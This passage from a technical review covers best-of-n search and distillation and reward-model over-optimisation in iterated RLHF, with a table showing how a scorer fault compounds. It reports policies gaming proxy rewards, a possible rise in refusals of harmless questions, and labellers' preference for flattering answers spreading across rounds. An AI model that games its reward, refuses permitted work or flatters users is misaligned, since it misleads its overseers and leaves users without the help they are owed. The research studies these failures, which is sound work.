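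The same search trees also supplied about 70,000 comparisons for training a process reward model, which then guided search at test time. Best-of-n and beam search each raised the StrongReject score by about 0.06 (to 0.939 with beam search) and the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 3 points. A preference-trained model became safer under search, but the evaluator rewarded safety directly, as in the earlier tests of harmlessness.

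The tests also provide little evidence about rare failures, because the model gave only its most likely answer when it was not searching. Whether the model refuses too often is also unclear. XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusal, includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, but the team used only the harmful ones. InfoFlow scores fell in the third round for both models. Zhang and colleagues attribute a rival method's much larger fall on this test to refusals of harmless questions, so the third round may have begun to cause the same problem.

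### Distilling best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to produce in one sample the answer that best-of-n would have chosen. Sessa and colleagues train the policy to imitate the winning answers, which encourages it to cover every kind of answer that wins. They also lower the probability of the policy's own low-ranking answers, which concentrates it on the best kinds. Combining the two methods brought the policy closer to the best-of-n distribution than using either alone.

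The practical version applies the method repeatedly with n = 2. For each prompt, it draws two answers from an anchor policy and trains the current policy on the better one. The current policy also writes an answer and is penalized if it scores below both anchor answers. The anchor's weights are a slow moving average of the current policy's weights.

Applying best-of-n to the results of best-of-n is equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original policy. M rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^M, so ten rounds of choosing the better of two answers are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In a summarisation test, repeated rounds kept raising the reward after single-round versions had levelled off. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, a moving-average anchor produced the same reward as an anchor updated every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence from the original policy.

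Google used this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. The 7-billion-parameter version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following, but the two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of distillation. Sessa and colleagues present the method as an application of iterated amplification, but it relies on an external reward, which is the source of risk that Christiano hoped to avoid.

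A developer can also train the policy for best-of-n and keep using best-of-n after training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a policy learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones as n grows, because the scorer will choose between them. Tests on single samples would then be a poor guide to the answers users get.

### How a shift compounds

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers have a certain fault, a scorer always ranks faulty answers first, and training copies the result of best-of-4 exactly. The second column of the table shows the share of faulty answers when each round imitates best-of-4 from the previous round's policy, and the third shows the share when every round imitates best-of-4 from the original policy. The last column shows the share after the policy in the second column gets one more round of training, with a new scorer that always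 ranks faulty answers last.

| Rounds | Starting from the last policy | Starting from the original policy | After one more round with a corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1 in 16 million |
| 3 | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0015% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 0.4% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 64.1% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 0.4% | 93.5% |

Starting from the original policy stops the fault from spreading, but it also limits any improvement to what best-of-4 can achieve. Correcting the scorer early removes nearly all the faults. After six rounds, even a perfect scorer helps little, because the policy rarely produces a good answer to select.

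Repeated training rounds weaken a KL penalty if each round penalizes drift from the previous round's policy. With the same reward throughout, M rounds with penalty coefficient β have the same exact solution as one round with coefficient β/M, so five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.02. If every round uses the same reference policy instead, the solution doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

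In practice, training copies its target only approximately. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) found that taking only ten distillation steps per round, too few for the student to match its teacher fully, gave better results in the long run. When the experimenters instead kept training the teacher without distillation, it did not improve steadily, which they suspect was due to accumulated errors.

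### Over-optimisation across repeated rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested both remedies over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained a new proxy reward model and ran PPO against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

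Renewing the reward model each round reduced over-optimisation, though some remained. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, a distance that best-of-n would need roughly 10^87 samples to reach. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence for policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Proxy and gold scores also moved closer together, but most methods gained little after the third round.

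Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Feng and colleagues had similarly found that their evaluators guided search better after training from scratch on old and new data than after further training on new data alone. Averaging the proxies from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels when the proxies were small, but almost as well when they were larger.

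The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. With labels combined in the same way, policies that restarted improved every round, while those that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety in the policy's answers, much as in the last row of the table above.

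A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. In tests, this improved steadily on average and benefited from larger proxies, but it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards earlier rounds' improvements to the policy itself.

A new reward model can correct only the errors that its labels reveal. Here, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from a gold model and were correct by definition. Human labellers who prefer flattering answers would pass that preference on to every new reward model, and each round of training that continued from the previous policy could strengthen it.
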